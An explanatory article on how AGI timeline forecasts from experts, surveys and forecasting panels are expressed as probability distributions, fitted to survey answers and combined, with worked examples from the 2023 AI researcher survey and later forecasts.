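# Forecasting when AGI will arrive: turning expert and market opinion into probabilities, and updating them as time passes

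## What an AGI timeline distribution says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost everything a person can do, though people disagree about exactly what would count. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but governments, companies and individuals still have to plan around some date, so people forecast one. The forecast is usually called a "timeline".

AGI forecasts come from several kinds of people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Members of the public enter probabilities on platforms such as Metaculus, which score them as questions resolve. Traders on prediction markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A few small groups build quantitative models of AI progress, including the AI Futures Project, which has a core team of seven and is funded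 by donations and grants. None of these people has a track record on the arrival of AGI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at forecasts of AI progress over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

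Suppose one of these people says "I have a two-year timeline". The remark summarizes a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date and any remainder to "never". The two-year figure could be the mode (the single most likely year), the median (the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%), or the mean (the average of all the possible dates). It could also be some other percentile, such as the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival, which a cautious planner may care about more. Most published headline figures are medians, but in conversation people seldom say which one they mean, and the four can be years apart for the same set of beliefs.

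The mean also has a problem if AGI might never arrive, because "never" is not a date that can be multiplied by its probability and added to the others. Treating "never" as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite, even if its probability is only 0.1%, and giving it no value leaves the mean undefined. The usual fix is a conditional mean, which averages only over the cases where AGI arrives and makes sense only when reported with the probability that it never does. The median is more robust because it exists as long as the probability of "never" is below one half.

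### Four functions and one table

Statisticians have four standard ways to write a distribution over arrival dates. Let T be the date a named milestone arrives, and let t be a year.

- Cumulative probability is the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of year t: F(t) = P(T ≤ t).
- Density is the share of the total probability that falls in year t, as judged today: p(t) = F(t) − F(t − 1).
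- Survival probability is the chance that the milestone has still not arrived at the end of year t: S(t) = 1 − F(t). The word comes from medical statistics and means only that the event has not happened. It has nothing to do with anyone's survival.
- Hazard is the chance of arrival in year t, given that the milestone had not arrived when the year began: h(t) = p(t) / S(t − 1).

The figures below are invented, for a forecaster speaking at the end of 2026.

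| Year | Density p(t) | Cumulative F(t) | Survival S(t) | Hazard h(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2028 | 27% | 37% | 63% | 30% |
| 2029 | 21% | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| 2030 | 14% | 72% | 28% | 33% |
| 2031 | 7% | 79% | 21% | 25% |
| 2032 or later | 11% | 90% | 10% | – |
| Never | 10% | – | – | – |

The hazard for 2029 is that year's 21% density divided by the 63% probability that AGI had not arrived before the year began, or 33%. In 2030 the density drops to 14%, but the hazard is still 33%. Much of the density's fall after its peak comes from the growing share of possible futures in which AGI has already arrived, so the fall does not mean the forecaster expects progress to slow. The hazard removes this effect by counting only the futures in which AGI has not yet arrived. Multiplying the chances of getting past each year without AGI also gives the survival probability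 through 2029, which is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.42.

This forecaster could honestly report a one-year timeline (the 10th percentile, at the end of 2027), a two-year timeline (the mode, 2028) or a three-year timeline (the median, in 2029). The conditional mean depends heavily on how the 11% in the "2032 or later" row is spread over those years. Placing all of it at 2050 gives a conditional mean of about 2031, and placing it all at 2100 gives about 2037, while the mode and median stay the same.

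### Kokotajlo's curve of early 2026

A real distribution has the same features. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, has for years published full distributions, while most people publish a single date. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examined Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median as December 2030. The 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

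The mode and median differ because the distribution is skewed to the right. In early 2026 the peak was only about two years away, which left little room for probability before it, since the milestone cannot arrive in the past, but there was no such limit on later dates. About 27% of the probability fell at or before the peak and 73% after it, including any probability that the milestone never arrives. Reaching the median required another 23 percentage points, and because each year after the peak adds less probability than the year before, the median fell in 2030. The conditional mean would be later still. About a tenth of the probability lay more than 25 years away, and moving that tenth another decade later would add roughly a year to the mean without changing the mode or median.

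Ord also divided Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential terms: 28% for the rest of the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Dividing each term's share by the probability remaining at its start gives the hazard, which is 35% out of 72%, or 49%, for the next term and 13% out of 37%, or 35%, for the following one. Because the current term had less than three years left, the three periods are better compared by yearly hazard, which is roughly 11%, 15% and 10%. These hazards are a good deal flatter than the density suggests. On these numbers, the density falls after the next term mainly because less probability remains, not because Kokotajlo thought the danger would pass after 2028.

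Several newspapers missed the difference between mode and median in an earlier forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note seven months later to explain that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

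The early 2026 curve no longer reflects what Kokotajlo thinks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which he co-wrote, puts the chance of the same milestone arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, provided nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. The older curve put the chance of it arriving by January 2029, a year later, below 30%.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

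Ord used the curve to argue that most of us should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by holding a broad distribution. People tend to sort forecasters into a camp with short timelines and a camp with long ones, and then try to work out which is right, but Ord thinks this is a mistake for most of us.

Part of the argument is that informed people from several fields, with different evidence and rules of thumb, still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that an equally well-placed person sees the matter more clearly, though among equals that should happen about half the time. The other part is that the experts are much less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, who is considered a leading voice for short timelines, had an 80% interval of about 25 years. In the 2023 exchange *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy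 and Ege Erdil of Epoch gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that could do 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Ord points out that their three curves had the same skewed shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a lot. By 2026 Kokotajlo's estimate had moved later and Erdil's had moved earlier.

Ord imagines a policymaker who grasps Kokotajlo's curve and concludes that AGI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord admits that this undersells the information in the curve, but it is a better summary than "four years", which nearly everyone would hear as "between three and five". Oversimplifying a distribution can also lead to bad plans. Ord's own distribution, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. It gives about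 a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. A book needs around five years to have its effect, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A planner who reduced the distribution to "soon" might have dropped the project, while one who reduced it to "2038" would have made no allowance for the chance that such AI arrives within five years.

The argument from peers depends on the forecasters being peers, and Todd's scoring suggests that recent errors did not cancel out, because most groups were wrong in the same direction. That seems a good reason to give more weight to the forecasters who did better, and so to move probability earlier. It is a weaker reason to narrow the curve, because 18 months of faster progress than expected is little evidence of what would happen if an obstacle turned up later. Still, a curve that was properly broad in March could be too broad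 by November if something informative happened in between, and the November forecasters believe that something did. Even they leave at least a third of the probability after 2027. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord still argued for broad timelines and thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. That estimate is not directly comparable with the November figures, because Ord and the AI Futures Project are forecasting different events.

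### Milestones, and why their dates do not line up

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term "AGI", because people define it differently, and forecasts a series of narrower milestones instead. Most of the dates in current debate are for three of these milestones and two others from surveys of researchers.

| Milestone | It has arrived when | Fine print |
|---|---|---|
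| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasibility counts, adoption does not. Tasks where being human is the point, such as jury service, are left aside. |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | As for HLMI |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can do all the coding at a company that is building AGI | The AI may use 5% of the project's computing power. |
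| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all of AI research and development, and chooses experiments as well as the best human researcher | It must also qualify as an Automated Coder. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work | In the model: with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs. |

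Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve was for TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a plainer test for the Automated Coder, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The term HLMI has had two meanings. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2023 survey's definition is much more demanding, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, at one point attaches the older definition to the 2023 survey's dates, though its summary uses the correct one.

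A forecast date means little without its milestone. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 for the Automated Coder and around mid-2029 for TED-AI, the latter about a year and a half earlier than his previous median of December 2030. Two headlines could therefore have given dates a year apart and both reported his beliefs on the same day. The gap grows when forecasters look at different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. A more precise milestone doesn't always help. The date for automating 99% of remote jobs depends on the jobs that are hardest to automate, and people may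 reserve some of those for humans because the law requires a responsible person, which has little to do with how capable the AI is.

A timeline forecast can also be conditional. Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date on that condition. If they also think a deliberate slowdown has a 20% chance of happening and would rule out arrival by then, their unconditional probability is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. They may therefore agree with someone whose unconditional forecast is 40%, even though the published numbers differ.

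Forecasts for different milestones can be compared when one milestone implies the other. If reaching milestone A guarantees that milestone B has already arrived, a consistent forecaster must give B at least as high a cumulative probability as A at every date. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to qualify as an Automated Coder, so a forecaster's curve for the researcher should never rise above their curve for the coder. The two survey milestones should follow a similar rule. A machine that can do every task can, on any natural reading, do every occupation, so full automation of labour (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or at most shortly after it. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, though they suspected that it was partly due to how they had framed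 the questions.

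## From survey answers to a curve for each expert

Those two dates come from researchers who each typed a few numbers into text boxes. Grace and colleagues later fitted curves to the numbers, and the respondents never saw those curves. A probability for 2031 read off one of them therefore comes partly from the expert and partly from the analyst.

The five steps are to choose the milestone, choose the wording of the question, collect a few points, fit a curve to them, and check the curve against the answers. The 2023 survey is a useful example because its raw answers are public and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked them from scratch. The survey is three years old, so its dates are examples here, not evidence of what AI researchers think now.

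### Choosing the milestone

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates in the 2023 survey arises at the first step. Grace and colleagues assigned questions to respondents at random, so the people who answered about tasks should have been much like those who answered about occupations. The gap was also large in earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. The two curves are closer together early on, reaching 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

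The questions differed in more than their definitions. Before asking about all occupations, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could do four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced every worker.

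Sarma and colleagues make that last misreading when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the wording ruled out a deployment requirement.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as framings of a single question and pools the answers with equal weight. Together with a different way of combining respondents, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Part of the argument for pooling is that readers will remember only one number, and without a pooled one they pick the earlier of the two. Among 20 articles citing the survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave a date only for HLMI, and none gave a date only for FAOL.

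But the pooled date answers neither question. Someone who wants to know when machines could do every task gets a figure based half on answers about occupations, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. It seems safer to report both dates and admit that nobody can explain the gap between them. A new survey could also ask the same people about both milestones, so that they can compare their two answers and say whether they intended the difference.

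### Choosing the wording

Each point on a cumulative curve pairs a date with a probability, so researchers can fix either one and ask experts for the other. Under the fixed-years wording, experts might estimate the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, they might estimate the number of years until there is a 50% chance that HLMI has arrived. An expert with a settled curve in mind would give answers on the same curve either way.

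Grace and colleagues gave each wording to a random half of the respondents. These are the median answers, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
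| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For HLMI, the median respondent puts the 50% mark 20 years away under one wording and 40 years away under the other. The 10% mark doubles as well, from 5 years to 10. (The stray 40 in the table goes back to an error in an earlier survey, which Grace and colleagues kept so that the results would stay comparable.)

A similar gap remains after curve fitting. The combined curve reaches 50% after 17 years (2040) for the half of the sample given fixed probabilities, and after 34 years (2057) for the half given fixed years. The headline date of 2047 comes from giving the two wordings equal weight. If Grace and colleagues had used only one wording, that date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later, with no change in what the respondents believed.

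The effect also appears in another survey and on questions other than HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a survey that began in 2019, found that the fixed-probabilities wording produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years wording. In the 2023 data on retail salespeople, the median respondent given fixed years put a 50% chance on automation by 2043. About 85% of respondents given fixed probabilities chose an earlier year for the 50% mark.

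It is unclear why this happens. People may treat the numbers in a question as hints, so that someone offered 10, 20 and 40 years takes these as the sensible range and spreads their probability across it. Some evidence from related questions supports this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence, and their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the experimenters asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers would probably vary less.

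Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate dates, so weighting the two equally is a reasonable default for a large survey. An interviewer who has half an hour with one expert can do better by asking both ways. The expert might say "20 years" when asked how long it will take for AGI to be 50% likely, but "30%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years. They would then have to change one of the answers, and their reasons for choosing are probably more useful than either number.

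### Collecting the points

Surveys usually collect three points per person, and some of the answers contain errors. Some respondents to the 2023 survey wrote a calendar year instead of a number of years, which is easy to fix. Another 196 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the dates got later. Cumulative probabilities can't fall over time, so Grace and colleagues dropped those answers.

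An answer of "never" is harder to turn into a number. When a respondent wrote "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. This choice made no difference to their curves, but the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000. Fewer than one respondent in a hundred writing "never" would be enough to produce that mean.

The fitted curves have the same problem. Both survey teams used gamma curves, which eventually climb to 100%. As Zhang and colleagues point out, some respondents may think the milestone might never arrive, and forcing their curves up to 100% probably makes them too steep.

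A simple repair is to ask for the probability of never, n, as a separate question, and then fit an ordinary curve G(t) to the cases where the milestone does arrive. The full curve is

F(t) = (1 − n) × G(t)

and it levels off at 1 − n. If n is 20%, the curve can never rise above 80%, however far ahead one looks. Even without the extra question, an answer of "never" for the 90% date carries information, because it can only come from someone who puts n at 10% or more.

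### Fitting a curve

If a study has only one question in one wording, Adamczewski thinks it may be best to report only the raw answers. A curve is needed to estimate the probability for a year the survey did not ask about, or to combine the two wordings, which otherwise have no common scale. A curve is also needed to compare surveys from different years, because "within 10 years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey.

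Our example expert gives the median HLMI answers under fixed probabilities, which are 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. These medians come from three separate questions, so possibly no respondent gave all three answers.

Suppose the analyst chooses a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell shape. Two numbers fix it completely, the median m and a spread σ:

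F(t) = Φ( ln(t / m) / σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which reaches 10% at −1.28 and 90% at +1.28. The expert's second answer gives m = 20. The first answer requires ln(5 / 20) / σ = −1.28, which gives σ = 1.08. These two answers fix the curve, and its value at 50 years is Φ(0.85), or about 80%, whereas the expert said 90%. A lognormal is symmetrical in ratios, so if the 10% date is a quarter of the median, the 90% date has to be four times the median, which is 80 years rather than 50.

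The analyst could instead spread the error over all three points. One such lognormal gives about 9%, 57% and 88% at the three dates, each slightly different from the expert's answer.

A gamma curve also has two parameters, a shape and a scale, so it generally cannot pass through three points either. Here, though, a gamma curve through the first two answers comes close to the third, giving 89% at 50 years and reaching 90% two or three years later. A third option is to join the points with straight lines, starting from zero today, which matches all three answers exactly.

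| Years from the survey | Expert's answer | Lognormal | Gamma | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 100 | – | 93% | 99% | not determined |

The gamma does much worse for respondents with a long tail. Suppose an expert answers 10, 20 and 150 years. A gamma through the first two points reaches 90% after only 35 years and is practically 100% by 150 years, so it omits the expert's considerable doubt about the far future.

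Software that fits a gamma doesn't have to go through the first two points. It looks for the curve with the smallest total error, and so the result depends on how the analyst measures error. Grace and colleagues used squared error. If p is the probability that the expert stated for a date and q is the curve's value there, the total is

squared error = Σ (p − q)²

Under this rule, a ten-point miss adds 0.01 to the total error wherever it falls. A curve can overshoot a stated 90% or undershoot a stated 10% by at most ten points, because it must stay between 0% and 100%, whereas a miss at the 50% point can add up to 0.25. When no gamma curve fits all three answers, the total error is therefore often smallest when the curve matches two of them and misses the 10% or the 90%.

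Adamczewski found this pattern in the data. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the examples where the curve missed one answer badly, that answer was always the 10% or the 90%, never the 50%. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These look close on a graph, but the respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's were about 7,000 to 1. The analysis therefore treated someone who saw a 10% chance of waiting longer than 150 years as having practically ruled it out.

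Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

log loss = −Σ [ p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) ]

For each point, this loss is smallest when q equals p, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0% or 100% while p does not. A fitted value of 99.98% where the expert answered 90% adds more than 25 times as much log loss as an equally large miss at the 50% point. Fits made this way no longer throw away an end point, but they still cannot match every set of three answers, because the gamma has only two parameters.

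Interpolated curves remove that restriction. The straight-line version in the table is the crudest kind. Its yearly density is 2% for the first five years, jumps to 2.7% and then drops to 1.3% after year 20, and no expert believes in those jumps. Adamczewski used a smoother family of curves that passes exactly through any number of points. The method is proprietary, but the fitted curves for this survey are public. The smoothness between the points still comes from the analyst, since the respondent expressed no view on it.

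Switching to log loss, to interpolated curves, or to other standard families such as the Weibull hardly changed the combined curve for the whole survey. Adamczewski found this somewhat surprising and does not claim to understand it fully. A large part of the explanation must be that most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging also dilutes the errors in the others. If 15% of the curves are ten percentage points too high at some date, the average of all the curves is only 1.5 points too high.

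So an analyst who only wants the survey's combined median can use almost any reasonable curve. The choice matters when estimating how likely one expert thinks AGI is to arrive in the next two years, or only after a very long wait.

### Checking the curve against the answers

The minimum check is to compare the fitted curve with the expert's answers at the same dates, preferably in odds, because the worst errors are nearly invisible in percentages.

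At dates the expert did not mention, the probability can depend heavily on the type of curve. In the table above, three curves fitted to the same answers give a 0.3%, 1% and 2% chance of HLMI within a year. The lognormal gives a 7% chance that HLMI takes more than a century, compared with less than 1% for the gamma. It is better to ask experts for next year's probability than to read it from a curve whose earliest fixed point is five years away.

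The best check is to show the expert the finished curve, along with a few of its less obvious implications, and let them object. This takes a few minutes with one expert, but it was not practical with 2,778 people.

### Surveys since 2023

Katja Grace led a fourth survey in the same series in 2024, and the results were due soon, according to AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods. More recent expert opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who answer new questions in regular waves.

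The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote gives a different definition, based on top human performance with no cost limit.) Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such AGI exists. They then gave the year, assuming this happens.

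This two-part format deals with "never" properly, or at least with "not this century". The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100. Supposing it happens, they gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% turns them into an ordinary cumulative curve:

| By the end of | Supposing it happens before 2100 | Without that supposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
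| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the result as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but this assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the curve passes 50% in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and multiplying medians does not generally give the median of each expert's own product.

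These forecasts may also underestimate the pace of progress. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR, which measures this, published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That fits Todd's finding that AI experts have recently underestimated progress. But this is only one benchmark, and it is weak evidence about whether 2050 is too late for AGI.

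In the AGI question, experts forecast when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which may differ from when it actually arrives. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. The Institute uses the panel's verdict so that it can eventually score the forecasts. The same approach caused a lot of confusion in an earlier wave.

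That question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three things that a respondent might have been estimating:

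- the probability that progress will be rapid
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of the panel that will choose "rapid"

Even a perfectly consistent forecaster can give different numbers for the chance of rapid progress, the chance that the panel picks "rapid", and the share of the panel that picks it. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel will pick "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. The best answer for the share of the panel depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, the same belief calls for an answer of 35% under squared error, which LEAP uses, and 20% under absolute error.

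Hardly anyone works this out in the middle of a long survey, and the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said they had misread it. Since nobody can tell how many others did, the 23% has no clear meaning.

Yarrow Bouchard was the first to notice the mistake. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) separately argues that even the slowest scenario was very ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. A respondent who expected less than that could only choose "slow", so a scenario's share as the "best match" of three is not the probability that the things it describes will happen. Starting the list with such an ambitious scenario may also make the others seem more ordinary than they would alone.

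The Institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". It also defended asking about the panel's verdict. It argued that a direct question about which scenario came true could never be scored, because people may still disagree in 2030, and that using the panel's verdict keeps one stubborn panelist's view from deciding the result. It added that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence and do not depend on this question.

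Those are fair points, but they are reasons to ask about the panel as well as the world. As titotal observes, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal proposes asking for the probability of each scenario first, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored. That would lengthen the survey slightly and remove most of the ambiguity.

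Who answers a survey matters at least as much as how the question is worded. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance was 2033. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to choose careers working on its risks, so this group was bound to give earlier dates than a cross-section of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar group, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The 2023 survey went to a much broader group, but only 15% of the people it reached replied.

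The summit's organisers also didn't ask for dates at any probability above 50%, so the later half of the curve is guesswork. A lognormal curve through the two medians reaches 90% in about 2046, while a gamma curve reaches it in about 2042. A respondent who thought there was a 30% chance that such AI would never arrive could have given the same two dates as one who was certain it would arrive.

Surveys often report results like these as a share of respondents, which is easy to mistake for a probability. At the summit, 73% of respondents gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, which does not mean that the group put the chance at 73%. If every respondent had given exactly 50%, the share would have been 100%, but the group's probability would still have been 50%.

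## Combining several forecasters into one distribution

To get a probability for a whole group, an analyst has to combine the members' individual curves. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can give dates decades apart. Each assumes a different reason for the forecasters' disagreement.

### Four ways to combine curves

Each forecaster's cumulative curve shows the probability that AGI will have arrived by a given year. An analyst can combine the curves by picking a year and combining the probabilities forecasters give for it, or by picking a probability and combining the years in which the curves reach it.

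The simplest method is the mean of the probabilities. Each forecaster gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

A weighted average of the forecasters' distributions is called a mixture. It suits someone who thinks that one of the forecasters has the right picture of AI progress but doesn't know which. Each forecaster's weight is then the probability that theirs is the right one. AI Impacts combined the 2023 answers about HLMI in this way, averaging 1,714 fitted curves. A minority view keeps its full weight in a mixture, so if one of ten equally weighted forecasters is certain that AGI will arrive next year, the group's probability for next year is at least 10%.

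However, the mean barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. In an example from Adamczewski, two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and the mean is 5.5%. If the lower forecast were ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the mean would only fall to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds responds much more strongly. The odds are the probability that the milestone has arrived divided by the probability that it hasn't, and the analyst multiplies them together, each raised to the power of its weight:

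o(t) = o₁(t)^w₁ × o₂(t)^w₂ × … × oₙ(t)^wₙ, where oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t))

F(t) = o(t) / (1 + o(t))

Forecasts of 1% and 10% are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. If the 1% forecast were 0.1% instead, the combined odds would be about 1 to 95, or 1.0%. This lower result is an improvement if the forecaster had good reason to say 0.1%, but the method does not discount extreme forecasts, which is a mistake if the people who make them are overconfident.

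It also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. Odds of zero make the whole product zero, so a single respondent who says 0% overrules everyone else. A single 100% has infinite odds and makes the group certain. If the group contains both, the result is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Many respondents to the 2023 survey answered 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds to them. This rounding affects values near 100% more than values near 0%, because computers can store much smaller distances from zero than from one.

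An analyst can avoid this by capping the extremes, for instance by replacing everything below 1% with 1% and everything above 99% with 99%, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean roughly matches the ordinary mean when the caps are 10% and 90%. Those caps are drastic for this survey, because it asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

The median takes the middle probability in each year:

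F(t) = the middle value of F₁(t), F₂(t), …, Fₙ(t)

With the median, only the order of the forecasts matters, so an answer of 0% has no more influence than any other answer below the middle. The median also gives the same curve whether the analyst combines the probabilities for each year or the years in which forecasters reach each probability. When the median curve reaches 20%, half the other curves have already reached it and half have not, so that year is also the median of the years in which the forecasters reach 20%. Adamczewski chose the median for this convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

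The last method averages the dates at which the forecasters reach a given probability:

t(p) = w₁t₁(p) + w₂t₂(p) + … + wₙtₙ(p)

A few very late dates can pull the average far beyond most forecasts, because a date cannot be earlier than today but has no upper limit. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20, and the mean was 1,310. Averaging dates can mislead even without such outliers. If one forecaster is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2050, the average is 2040, a year that both rule out. Averaging their probabilities instead gives each date a 50% chance.

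### What the choice did to the 2023 survey

Adamczewski's reanalysis gave very different dates from the published ones. These are the years in which each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%:

| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

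(The 50% date for FAOL is Adamczewski's figure. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

For the bottom row, unlike the HLMI row, Adamczewski pooled the two milestones and used the median instead of the mean. Switching to the median hardly changes the 50% date for either milestone alone, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from adding the answers about occupations.

Taking the median mainly narrows the curve. From the first two rows, the mean of the pooled answers would be about 36% in 2051, halfway between 20% for FAOL and slightly over 50% for HLMI. In 2110 it would be 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. So the mean puts roughly a 30% chance on arrival between about 2050 and 2110, while the median of the same answers puts about 60% on nearly the same period.

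For an extreme example, suppose five forecasters are each certain AGI will arrive in a different year: 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100. The mean of their probabilities that AGI has arrived rises by 20 percentage points in each of those years. The median stays at zero until 2040, then jumps to 100% because three of the five expect AGI by then. Using the median therefore produces a forecast that is certain of 2040, even though the individual forecasts span 70 years.

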